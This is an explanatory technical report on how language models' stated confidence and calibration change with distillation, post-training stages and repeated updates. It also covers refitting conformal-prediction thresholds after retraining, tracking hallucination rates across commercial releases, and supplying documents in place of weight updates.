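An estimator trained on early checkpoints has to work on later versions of the model. Another approach is to train the model to describe itself, in the hope that its descriptions will change as it does. Developers already do this, often unintentionally, because training that teaches a model new answers can also teach it how much confidence to state.

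### Confidence copied from a better-informed teacher

In on-policy distillation, a model called the student writes its own answers, and a teacher model supplies better probabilities for each token. In some versions the teacher is the student itself with extra help in its prompt, such as a correct solution. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, examined what this does to the confidence a model states at the end of an answer, such as "Confidence: 0.85". The training minimizes

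L = Σ KL( P(next token | question, text so far) ‖ P(next token | question, solution, text so far) )

where the sum runs over all tokens of the student's answer, including the stated confidence.

Suppose the student gets a question right 40% of the time. With the solution in its prompt, the teacher is almost always right and outputs a confidence of 0.98. That confidence is accurate for the teacher, but the student learns to output 0.98 too, even though it won't have the solution after deployment.

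The bias comes from the kind of help the teacher gets. If its prompts contained helpful and misleading material in the right proportions, its chance of success would average out to the student's own:

mean over prompts of P(right | question, extra material) = P(right | question)

Developers supply only correct solutions, so the teacher's average is higher than the student's.

The experiments used Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions and on requests that require software tools. Distillation raised average stated confidence in every case, but it raised accuracy by more. The gap between the two therefore shrank in all eight comparisons, although Zhang and colleagues write that distillation made overconfidence worse. On chemistry, for example, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 31% to 49% and its mean confidence from 90% to 97%. The models were badly overconfident before distillation,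 which improved their accuracy but not their ability to recognize which answers might be wrong.

### Replacing the copied confidence

The repair, called CaOPD, trains the student to report the fraction of its own answers that are right. For each training question, the student writes several answers, usually eight, and a program grades them. If three of the eight are right, the program replaces the stated confidence with 0.375, both in the student's answer and in the solution shown to the teacher. Distillation then proceeds as before. The confidence comes after the answer, so replacing it has little effect on what the student learns about the answer.

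The success rates stay up to date during training because the researchers keep measuring them on new answers from the current model. This requires a way to grade the answers. When Zhang and colleagues replaced grading with a count of how often the student agreed with the better-informed teacher, expected calibration error (ECE) on chemistry was almost the same (0.271 compared with 0.266).

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for miscalibration is an alternative, but it came with lower accuracy. On chemistry, one such method, RLCR, reached 65.8% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.143. CaOPD, applied to a stronger form of distillation, reached 80.3% with an ECE of 0.141. Without CaOPD, that form of distillation had an ECE of 0.157, so CaOPD made less difference where the model was usually right.

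The success rate is calculated per question, so right and wrong answers to the same question get the same target. Like Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), training on this rate teaches the model how often it can answer a question but can't teach it to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### Results after two updates

The researchers trained a model on tool use and then on chemistry to imitate a series of updates. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on chemistry questions.

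| Training | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | SPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.307 |
| Distillation on chemistry | 49.1% | 0.972 | 0.486 | 0.387 |
| Distillation on tool use, then chemistry | 46.2% | 0.968 | 0.513 | 0.230 |
| Distillation on tool use only | 36.7% | 0.961 | 0.599 | 0.353 |
| CaOPD on chemistry | 50.0% | 0.382 | 0.266 | 0.599 |
| CaOPD on tool use, then chemistry | 48.6% | 0.438 | 0.126 | 0.662 |
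| CaOPD on tool use only | 44.3% | 0.334 | 0.358 | 0.348 |

SPR, or strict pairwise ranking, is the chance that a right answer has strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. It differs from AUC in how it treats ties:

AUC = SPR + ½ × P(tie)

A model that always states a confidence of 1.0 has an AUC of 0.5 but an SPR of 0. A low SPR can therefore mean either that the model ranks its answers badly or that it states the same confidence most of the time. After the two updates, CaOPD ranked the answers better than ordinary distillation by either measure. Its SPR was 0.662, so its AUC was at least 0.662, while ordinary distillation's SPR of 0.230 means its AUC was at most 0.615.

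Zhang and colleagues call the failure of ordinary distillation "calibration forgetting". The chemistry results hardly support that name. ECE was already 0.486 after training on chemistry alone, so the model had little calibration to forget. CaOPD also had an advantage in this test because it had just trained the model on measured success rates for chemistry.

The last row shows the results without graded answers from the subject being tested. A model trained with CaOPD only on tool use had a mean confidence 11 points below its accuracy on chemistry, yet its ECE was 0.358, so it must have been far too confident on some questions and far too doubtful on others. Its SPR was no better than with ordinary distillation. It had learned to state lower confidence but not to tell which chemistry questions it could answer. Olmo's result was more encouraging, with an SPR of 0.411 compared with 0.287.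 Even so, a developer who adds a new subject will probably need graded answers from that subject.

### Two kinds of self-distillation

Kaplan and colleagues' use of self-distillation to protect old facts need not conflict with these results. Their teacher was a frozen earlier copy of the model that saw the same text as the student. It had less information about the new facts than the student did, whereas a teacher with the solution in its prompt has information the student will lack after deployment. Kaplan and colleagues also trained on fixed question-and-answer pairs and measured whether old answers were still right, while Zhang and colleagues trained on the student's own answers, with a confidence attached, and measured whether stated confidence matched accuracy.

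A model can retain facts without staying calibrated. The form of distillation in the table was designed to preserve a model's earlier abilities, and adding an earlier round of training on tool use lowered the model's accuracy on chemistry by only 3 points, but its confidence was still about 50 points too high. The two teachers could cause opposite errors in one model, because an outdated teacher keeps the token probability of new answers low and a better-informed one raises the stated confidence.

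### Calibration across the stages of post-training

Distillation is only one step in turning a pretrained model into a finished product. The other steps can be studied in the Tülu 3 series because its developers published a checkpoint after each stage. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked the 8-billion-parameter version 22,267 trivia questions at each stage. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which doesn't automatically fall as answers get longer. The table covers answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. The number of these answers and the share that were wrong are calculated from the published percentages.

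| After this stage | Answers at 0.95 or above | Wrong answers among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | about 1,510 | 63 | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 3,210 | 258 | 8% |
| Preference training | about 5,360 | 621 | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | about 6,330 | 852 | 13% |

In a well-calibrated model, at most 5% of these high-confidence answers would be wrong. The pretrained model met that standard, and each later stage moved the model further from it. But the model also gave far more correct answers with high confidence after the later stages, so the rise in confident errors from 63 to 852 overstates the loss of reliability. The exact counts are uncertain because the paper gives 23, 38 and 63 confident errors for the same pretrained model in different places.

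In AbstentionBench, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu model abstained more often on unanswerable questions after the same kinds of training. If the two model sizes behave alike, abstention improved while another form of self-report got worse, and a developer who tracked only abstention would have missed the decline.

Part of such changes comes from the prompt format. Huang and colleagues tested three other finished models with a chat format and with the bare prompts they had used for the pretrained versions. They attribute most of the increase in confident errors to the changed weights, but by their counts, with bare prompts only 15% of the increase remained in Llama 3 8B, 34% in Qwen3-8B and 51% in Mistral 7B. Anyone comparing a model's confidence before and after an update should therefore keep the prompt the same.

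Preference training can raise a model's confidence because of how its loss works. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the common form, widening the gap in probability between the preferred and the rejected response always lowers the loss, however wide the gap already is. Capping this gap helped mainly in long training runs. After one pass through the data, Mistral 7B made 1,591 confident errors with the cap and 1,630 without it, but after eight passes it made 1,559 with the cap and 2,409 without it. Calibration still got worse with the cap, as expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.279 after the first pass to 0.332 after the eighth.

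Supervised fine-tuning looks better for calibration in studies that train directly on a task's correct answers. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised accuracy more but left the model overconfident, while supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* reports the same calibration advantage over reinforcement learning and DPO. In its DPO training on trivia, though, the rejected response was always an empty string, which teaches a model to prefer answering over not answering but doesn't teach it which answers are wrong.

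*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that such failures occur because developers optimize what they measure and generally don't measure calibration.

### Where a reasoning model's confidence is informative

Training can also change where in an answer confidence is useful. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same math problems. One learned from a larger model's correct solutions, one from reinforcement learning, and one from on-policy distillation with the larger model as teacher. They measured confidence by how strongly the model's probabilities concentrated on a few possible next tokens.

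The AUC in the table measures how well the model's confidence before any reasoning predicted whether it would solve a problem. The other columns show average accuracy on four math tests when the researchers took the most common answer from either all the model's attempts or only the most confident 10%.

| Training | AUC before reasoning | All attempts | Most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
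| Larger model's solutions | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's initial confidence was misleading, but its confidence over a whole solution helped identify correct solutions. Distillation had the opposite effect, and late in its reasoning the distilled model was more confident in wrong attempts than in right ones. An application that uses initial confidence to send hard problems to a person could therefore fail after an update that changes only the training method, even if accuracy stays about the same.

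### Repeated rounds of self-revision

If one round of training can disrupt a model's calibration, several rounds might make it steadily worse. The closest evidence comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which Llama 2 7B and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model answered exam questions, then criticized and revised their answers over several rounds. The researchers report that expected calibration error (ECE) tended to rise from round to round, and that high-confidence answers were less accurate in the fifth round than in the first. The weights didn't change between rounds, so this is only an analogy to repeated updates.

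The researchers also tried correcting the confidence with a small network that chooses a temperature for each task. They applied it before the first round, after every round, or once after the last. According to the abstract, correcting after every round worked best, but in the detailed results and the conclusion, a single correction at the end did best. Correcting only at the start did poorly, as expected if later revisions shift the model's confidence. It is harder to explain why correcting after every round also left a high ECE, since that schedule also ends with a fresh correction. The researchers suggest that the revisions in between weakened its effect. The result supports checking calibration on the final version of a model, even if it was corrected earlier.

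### Explanations that follow a model's behavior

CaOPD keeps a model's confidence current by repeatedly measuring its success. Training a model once on labels about itself would take much less work, if the model still described itself correctly after it changed. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found something like this for explanations of behavior.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice exam questions that contained a hint, such as "Hint: A". The researchers recorded its answers with and without the hint, then trained it to say how its answer would change if the hint were removed. The training labels described the original model and stayed fixed. A KL penalty kept the model's answers close to the original ones, but they still drifted somewhat during training.

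On new questions where the trained model's current behavior differed from the original behavior described in the labels, its explanations matched the current behavior 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgments of people in Reddit stories and 63% for explanations of when the model would refuse a request. Without the penalty, the model's behavior drifted further, and its explanations matched the original behavior better than the current behavior.

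To check whether the new behavior was simply easier to explain, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original model on explanations of that behavior. It explained the behavior less well than the trained model did. They also copied internal activations from one question to another. Copies that shifted the model's answer tended to shift its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. The explanation therefore seems to use some of the same computation as the answer, which would account for the two changing together.

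### How many of the labels have to match

Guo and colleagues suspected that the effect requires the training labels to stay close to the model's current behavior. To test this, they replaced the fixed labels with new ones that described the model's behavior at each training step, then swapped a chosen share of these for random wrong labels.

When at least 70% of the labels were correct, the explanations matched the model's current behavior. At 60% or below, they matched neither the current model's behavior nor the original's. The model's answers agreed with the original model's about half the time at every setting, so similarity to the original model couldn't explain the difference.

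The 70% threshold comes from one model and one task, and other results in the paper don't fit it. In one experiment, Qwen trained on explanations of Llama 3.1 8B's behavior, which agreed with Qwen's original explanations in only 53% of cases. Qwen still described its own current behavior better than Llama's, although its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%. The threshold also depends on the learning rate. At the lower rate used in the main experiment, even many wrong labels did little harm. At higher rates, the model drifted further from its labels, yet the advantage for current behavior grew, which Guo and colleagues present as evidence against their own hypothesis.

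The effect also depends on the size of the update. In LoRA, the rank sets the size of the addition to the weights. The effect was absent at ranks up to 80 and appeared at 96. Many developers use ranks lower than 96.

### What a test on factual knowledge would need

These experiments concern explanations of behavior and don't show whether a model knows which facts it has gained or lost. In the closest one, the model learned the answers to invented science questions, such as which label a made-up classification gives to a "sorvian crystal", without any training in explaining them. When the questions then came with a hint, the model correctly described 90.5% of the time how its answer would change without the hint. It could therefore report a newly learned answer, but the experiment didn't test whether it knew that the answer was right.

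A model can predict its own answers perfectly and still be wrong about the world. Suppose an update changes a model's answer for Milan's country from Italy to Greece. The model could accurately report that it always answers "Greece", but if it treats that consistency as a sign of knowledge, it will report high confidence in a wrong answer.

A factual version of the test would first measure how often a model answers each question correctly, then train it to state those success rates, with a penalty for changing its answers. An update would then add some facts and remove others, without any new confidence labels. As in Wang and colleagues' tests, the questions affected by the update would be the informative ones. If the model's stated confidence rises on questions about the added facts and falls on questions about the removed ones, its self-reports have kept up with the change in its knowledge.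 If its stated confidence stays near the old success rates, the model has only memorized its labels. The test would again need an outside judge for comparison.

Outdated labels might be too few to be an obstacle. Olmo 3 7B changed on only 15% of Wang and colleagues' trivia questions, so labels from the earlier checkpoint would still have been right for the other 85%. A large edit or a narrow fine-tuning run could make many more labels wrong in one subject.

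The order of training would also need testing. Guo and colleagues always ran the other training alongside the explanation training, so the model was still learning to explain its behavior as that behavior changed. A deployed system's next update often comes months later and may include no explanation training. A model whose self-reports stay accurate when both kinds of training run together could still lose that accuracy after such an update.

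## Confidence thresholds in deployed systems that are retrained often

If a model's self-reports may not stay accurate after updates, a developer can adjust the software that uses those reports. This software typically releases an answer when the model's confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise, it abstains, searches for documents and tries again, or passes the question to a stronger model or a person.

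The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a wrong answer costs a company $20 and having a person answer costs $2. A model's answer with probability p of being right has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $20, so releasing it is cheaper than using a person when p is above 0.9. If an update leaves the model overconfident, so that answers scored just above 0.9 are right only 75% of the time, the system still releases them, at an average cost of $5 each instead of $2.

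After retraining, the number of questions sent to people can fall because the model has learned more or because it has become overconfident. Both can happen at once, as in the Tülu 3 series, so a drop in this number doesn't reveal overconfidence.

### How conformal prediction sets a threshold

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold from labeled examples so that a system misses the right answer no more often than a chosen rate. It doesn't need calibrated confidence. In its simplest form, it applies to questions with a fixed list of options, and each labeled example gets the score

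s = −log P(correct option | question)

A high score means that the model gave the correct option a low probability.

Suppose a developer has 19 labeled examples and wants to miss the right answer at most 10% of the time. They take the 18th smallest of the 19 scores as the threshold. For a new question, the prediction set contains every option whose score is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 1.6, for example, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.20.

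The new question's correct option also has a score, which makes 20 in total. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The set contains the correct option if that rank is 18 or lower, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. With n examples and a target error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

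and the brackets mean rounding up. With 200 examples and a 10% target, k is 181.

Coverage is the share of questions whose prediction set contains the right answer. The 90% guarantee is an average over all the examples the developer might have drawn, so a particular threshold can do worse. About one in twelve thresholds based on 19 examples will cover less than 80% of new questions. With 200 examples, coverage is typically within about 2 percentage points of 90%.

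The guarantee also applies to all questions together, so the error rate among the answers the system releases can be higher than the overall miss rate. Suppose the system releases an answer when the set has one option and passes the question to a person when it has several. If 50 of 100 sets have a single option and all 10 misses are among them, 20% of the released answers are wrong, even though coverage is 90%.

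The argument no longer holds after an update, because the 19 stored scores came from the old weights and the new question's score comes from the new ones. The new score is no longer equally likely to fall at each rank, so the old threshold loses its guarantee.

### Coverage after a series of updates

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, measured how much coverage is lost in practice. They fine-tuned five open models on eight sequences of tasks and kept the thresholds set before the updates, with a coverage target of 90%. One sequence was six tests from GLUE, a collection of short language tasks. Others moved from general questions to law or medicine, went through exam subjects in order of difficulty, or combined several of these changes. Seven sequences used questions with fixed options, and the eighth ended with writing code.

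The table shows losses at the end of a sequence, averaged over those seven. The averages are calculated from the paper's results for each sequence.

| Model | Coverage lost | Accuracy lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 20.7 points | 8.1 points | 2.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 17.9 points | 6.1 points | 2.9 |
| Llama 3 1B | 17.6 points | 5.4 points | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.6 points | 4.0 points | 6.1 |
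| Mistral 7B | 22.1 points | 4.4 points | 5.0 |

Shihab and colleagues report an average ratio of 3.4, although their overall averages give about 3.7. The largest ratio was for Llama 3 8B on GLUE, where coverage fell from 0.92 to 0.61 while accuracy stayed within three points of where it started. At 0.61 coverage, a system designed to miss 10% of right answers would have missed 39% of them.

The one run described in detail is less clear. After Pythia 1.4B was trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, its coverage on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 0.87 to 0.34, while its accuracy there changed by only two points. But its accuracy before the update was 0.30, and guessing among the three options would give 0.33, so it had almost no ability to lose. It was also at or below chance on two of the other five tasks.

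The size of the loss is uncertain too. In this run, average coverage over the six tasks fell to 0.67 after the first update, then fluctuated and ended at 0.93, above the target. Yet the paper's summary gives a 15-point loss at the end of the same sequence, averaged over three runs that supposedly differed by only a few points. The general finding that coverage can fall sharply while accuracy barely moves doesn't depend on the exact ratio.

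### Why accuracy doesn't show the damage

Accuracy depends only on which option has the highest probability. Coverage depends on how much probability the right option has, even when another option is ahead of it. Suppose a system keeps options with a probability of at least 0.20, and an update makes the model more certain of a wrong answer:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
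| Probability of the wrong option | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Probability of the right option | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Prediction set | Both options | Wrong option only |
| What the system does | Asks a person | Releases the wrong answer |

The model's top answer is wrong both before and after retraining, so accuracy doesn't change. But the system used to catch this mistake and now passes it on to the user.

Shihab and colleagues checked whether such shifts explain the lost coverage in the Pythia 1.4B run. For each task and training step, they measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of scores before and after training. This gap, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, explained 89% of the variation in lost coverage, while the change in accuracy explained 18%.

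Part of that relationship is true by definition, because coverage is the height of the cumulative curve at the threshold and so can't change by more than the largest gap between the curves. The measure also doesn't provide an early warning, because computing it requires labeled answers, and anyone who has those can measure coverage directly.

It does help explain why methods that preserve accuracy don't preserve coverage. Shihab and colleagues tried ten of them with Llama 3 8B on the combined sequence, including these:

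| Training method | Accuracy lost | Coverage lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 8.3 points | 33.1 points |
| Penalty for changing important weights (EWC) | 4.1 points | 28.5 points |
| Distillation from an earlier copy (LwF) | 3.8 points | 27.9 points |
| Repeating 5% of the old training examples | 1.7 points | 22.8 points |

Repeating old examples during retraining prevented nearly all of the loss of accuracy, but most of the loss of coverage remained. Training on an old example again raises the probability of its answer, which keeps that answer ranked first but also shifts the confidence scores. The old threshold fits only the old distribution of scores, so even training that helps accuracy can make the threshold wrong.

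These updates probably changed the models' confidence more than their knowledge. Shihab and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention layers. In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, training only those layers taught the model almost no new facts. An update that adds or removes many facts could shift the scores differently.

### Refitting each threshold

The repair is simple. For every task, the developer keeps 200 labeled examples that the model never trains on. After each update, they run these through the new model, sort the new scores and take the 181st smallest as that task's threshold. Shihab and colleagues call this calibration replay. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on the combined sequence:

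| Thresholds after the updates | Coverage lost |
|---|---|
| Old thresholds | 33.1 points |
| One new threshold, from the latest task only | 12.8 points |
| A new temperature for each task | 11.4 points |
| One new threshold, from all tasks together | 5.6 points |
| A new threshold for each task, from 200 examples | 1.8 points |
| A new threshold for each task, from 1,000 fresh examples | 1.1 points |

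A threshold shared across tasks guarantees its target coverage only on average. It would meet a 90% target with 98% coverage on one task and 82% on another, even though users of the second would get less than the target coverage.

The loss was 4.8 points with 50 examples per task, 2.9 with 100, and 1.8 with 200. The loss at 200 is about what the random choice of examples would cause, so the way to reduce it further is to label more examples.

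Refitting the threshold doesn't restore lost knowledge, and the model in the table was still about 8 points less accurate than before the updates. Good coverage also doesn't show that the prediction sets are useful, because a model that has forgotten everything can reach 90% by keeping nearly every option. Shihab and colleagues don't report the size of the sets. A developer should record how many questions are left with a single option, since a drop after refitting means that people have to handle more questions.

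The guarantee applies to questions with a list of options, but most chatbots write free text. For the sequence that ended in code, the researchers sampled 32 programs per problem, kept the most probable ones and counted a problem as covered if at least one passed its tests. Coverage for Llama 3 8B fell by 25 points, and refitting cut the loss to 2. The researchers treat the result as exploratory because sampled programs don't meet the conditions of the proof.

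### Stored answers that go out of date

Refitting assumes that the stored answers are still correct. This was always true in Shihab and colleagues' experiments, because training on a new task didn't change the correct answers for old tasks. But many real updates are made because some answers have changed.

Suppose 10 of the 200 stored answers are out of date and the update has taught the model their replacements. The model now gives the old answers a low probability, so their scores are among the highest. The 181st smallest score of all 200 is then also the 181st smallest of the 190 valid ones, and real coverage is about 95%. The threshold is now too lenient, so the system sends more questions to people than it needs to. With 20 outdated answers, the threshold would be the score of an outdated answer, and the prediction sets could become very large.

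The opposite error occurs when the world has changed but the model hasn't learned about it. The model's outdated answer then matches the stored example and counts as a success. This makes the threshold too strict, and real coverage is lower than the developer thinks.

Stored examples therefore need to be reviewed before each refit, at least for the kinds of fact that change. They also have to stay out of the training data. If an update includes them, the model will give their answers an unusually high probability, and the threshold will be too strict for questions the model hasn't seen.

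### Guessing rates across commercial releases

Companies that rent a commercial model can't inspect its weights and often can't see its token probabilities, but public tests of successive releases give them some idea of how much its behavior changes. One such test is AA-Omniscience. Its hallucination rate is the share of responses that were wrong answers, out of all those where the model didn't answer correctly, including those where it declined to answer.

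GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In November, its successor had a higher rate of 59% (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's rate also rose between releases (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). The table compares only figures from the same set of questions. The last column, which isn't in the published results, multiplies the hallucination rate by the share of responses that were not correct.

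| Releases | Question set | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6 Astra | Original | 92%, then 51% | 59%, then 63% | 38, then 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.2 Astra | v1.1 | 50%, then 59% | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon, then Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 4%, then 11% | 48%, then 58% | 2, then 5 |

The change to GPT-6 Astra looks like a real improvement in self-knowledge. Its accuracy rose four points to 63%, whereas a model that simply declined more often would have lost some right answers. It left about 18% of the questions unanswered or partly answered. If it had chosen those at random, it would have needed to know the answers to about 77% of all the questions to reach that accuracy, far more than its predecessor got right.

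The change from Argon to Carbon is harder to interpret. Per 100 questions, Carbon gave about 10 more right answers and 2 or 3 more wrong ones. It may have more knowledge, or it may have the same knowledge and decline fewer questions. Declining fewer questions can also raise accuracy on this test, because a model loses the point when it declines a question it could have answered correctly. For users, Carbon's answers were somewhat less reliable, with about 7% wrong compared with about 4% of Argon's.

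Comparing rates from different question sets can make an increase look like a decrease. On the new questions, the rate for Google's models rose from Argon's 4% to Carbon's later 11%. But Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon a rate of 15% on the original questions, and comparing that with Carbon's 11% would suggest that Google's models had started to guess less. For the new version, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy and those it had published, and added others.

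The choice of measure matters even more. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it changed the model's hallucination rate in its announcement from 4.2% to 2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%, according to Fortune (2026). Both companies found that the newer model did better, but their numbers otherwise differ greatly.

Scores have clearly risen over a longer period. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the best models scored only slightly above zero on its main index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. In October 2026, Carbon scored 54 on the harder questions.

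None of these figures shows how retraining affects a model's self-knowledge, because a new release may be an entirely new model rather than a retrained version of the old one. The most informative questions are those whose answers changed between versions, but the published rates don't identify them. The rates also come from the models' highest reasoning settings, while many applications use cheaper ones.

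### Fixed versions and notice of changes

A company can avoid unexpected updates by pinning the version, which means sending every request to one exact version of a model. Providers often offer dated versions for this purpose, and a general name that always refers to the latest model. An application that uses the general name can get a different model without any change to its own code.

Pinning a model version delays an update but rarely avoids it, because providers eventually retire old versions. If the provider announces the retirement date in advance, the company can run both versions on the same questions and refit its thresholds before it switches. With an open-weight model, the company can keep using the same weights indefinitely, though the model's knowledge will become increasingly out of date.

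New models can be released only days or weeks apart. Artificial Analysis noted that OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days. Google released three Gemini 4 models between the end of September and the middle of November. A company that always uses the latest model would have to repeat its checks every few weeks.

An updated model still needs to be checked even if its overall score improves. GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points on the Intelligence Index, a broad average of test results. But Artificial Analysis found that it lost 14 points on one question-answering test about software because it left out key facts more often than the previous version.

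To detect unannounced changes to a model, a company can ask it the same few hundred questions every day and track its accuracy, refusal rate and average confidence. A sudden shift in any of these is a reason to run the full set of tests.

### What to test after each update

No single test covers all the ways in which an update can upset self-knowledge. The table lists the main ones, with rough costs.

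| Test | Failure it catches | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask both versions 1,000 factual questions | Lost facts | 2,000 calls, or 1,000 with the old version's answers on file |
| Compare confidence on questions that only one version got right | Confidence that follows difficulty, not knowledge | No extra calls, but perhaps only 150 such questions |
| Measure coverage and refit the threshold for each task | Outdated thresholds | 200 labeled examples and 200 calls per task |
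| Mix 100 unanswerable questions with 100 answerable ones | Guessing or excessive refusal | 200 calls |
| Ask the model to confirm the old and the new answer to each replaced fact | Old answers that it still accepts | 2 calls per fact |
| Add a genuine, a false and a misleading document to questions it can answer | Misplaced trust in documents, as after many edits | 3 calls per fact, plus writing the documents |

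For an application with four tasks, 100 replaced facts and 100 facts for the document test, this comes to about 3,500 calls. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If a question has 200 tokens and an answer 50, the whole set costs about $3, or about $73 if the model also writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning per call. Measuring confidence by sampling ten answers multiplies the cost of those questions by ten.

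Labeling takes much more time. If a person needs two minutes to check an answer, the 800 examples for the four thresholds take about 27 hours. Most of that work is needed only once, but someone has to look for outdated answers before every later update.

The first test should include facts that the old version had learned less firmly and questions worded like the new training data. Both versions should get the same prompts.

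The results also have to be interpreted together. If accuracy is steady but coverage has fallen, new thresholds will probably fix the problem. If the model has lost facts, new thresholds will only send more questions to people, and the company may be better off keeping the old version or supplying the missing facts in documents. If the model refuses more answerable questions as well as more unanswerable ones, it has become more cautious without getting better at recognizing what it knows.

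With 200 examples, a fall in coverage from 0.90 to 0.61 is clearly real, but a fall of two or three points could easily be chance. Confirming a change that small takes more examples, or several updates in a row that shift coverage in the same direction.

### Updating the weights or supplying documents

A company can avoid many of these tests by leaving the weights unchanged and giving the model current documents with each question. The model then loses no old facts, and the company can correct a mistake by replacing a document. The system can also show the user where an answer came from.

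Shihab and colleagues' analysis shows what this does for a threshold. They derive an upper limit on the loss of coverage:

coverage lost ≤ M × L × d(old weights, new weights) + TV(old questions, new questions)

Here d is the distance between the two sets of weights, L limits how fast the scores can change as the weights move, and M is the greatest density of scores near the threshold. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the questions have changed. If the weights stay the same, the first term is zero, but the second isn't, because the documents are part of the model's input. A company that starts to supply documents or switches search programs should therefore refit its thresholds. Replacing a few documents in a large collection should matter much less.

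Outdated documents can cause the same problem as outdated facts in the weights. If a company only adds documents and never revises or removes them, a search may return one that is no longer true. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about Scotland's head of state, for which the search finds a text written while Elizabeth II was alive.

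ERASE updates a collection of stored facts whenever a new document arrives. It searches for facts related to the document and has a language model decide whether the document supports, contradicts or doesn't affect each one. It marks contradicted facts as false from then on or rewrites them, for example by replacing Elizabeth II with Charles III. It then adds the new facts. Each entry keeps a dated record of when it was true, which the model sees when it answers.

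The researchers tested ERASE on news articles about facts that had changed between 2021 and 2024, and on invented conversations in which people's jobs and hobbies changed. For the news questions, the model had to choose among all the answers that had been correct at some time. ERASE was more accurate than ordinary retrieval by 7 to 13 percentage points with Mixtral-8x7B and by 6 to 10 with Llama 3 8B. It did no better than ordinary retrieval when a change had unstated consequences, such as someone having new coworkers after changing jobs. Hase and colleagues found the same weakness in weight editing when they edited a fact about a person's school.

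For facts that change often, such as prices and officeholders, adding documents to the prompt is better than changing the weights. The company can see and correct the documents, and the model's confidence seems to respond to them, as it did when Kadavath and colleagues added an article about the rodeo hall of fame. Changing the weights makes more sense for teaching a new format or the vocabulary of a whole field, which no single document covers. It also avoids a search and a longer prompt for every question, which can matter in an application with many users.

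Supplying documents works only when the search finds the right one. If it finds nothing, the model answers from memory, and it may be just as confident in an outdated fact as it was when the fact was true. For questions whose answers change often, the system should abstain when the search finds nothing, however confident the model is.
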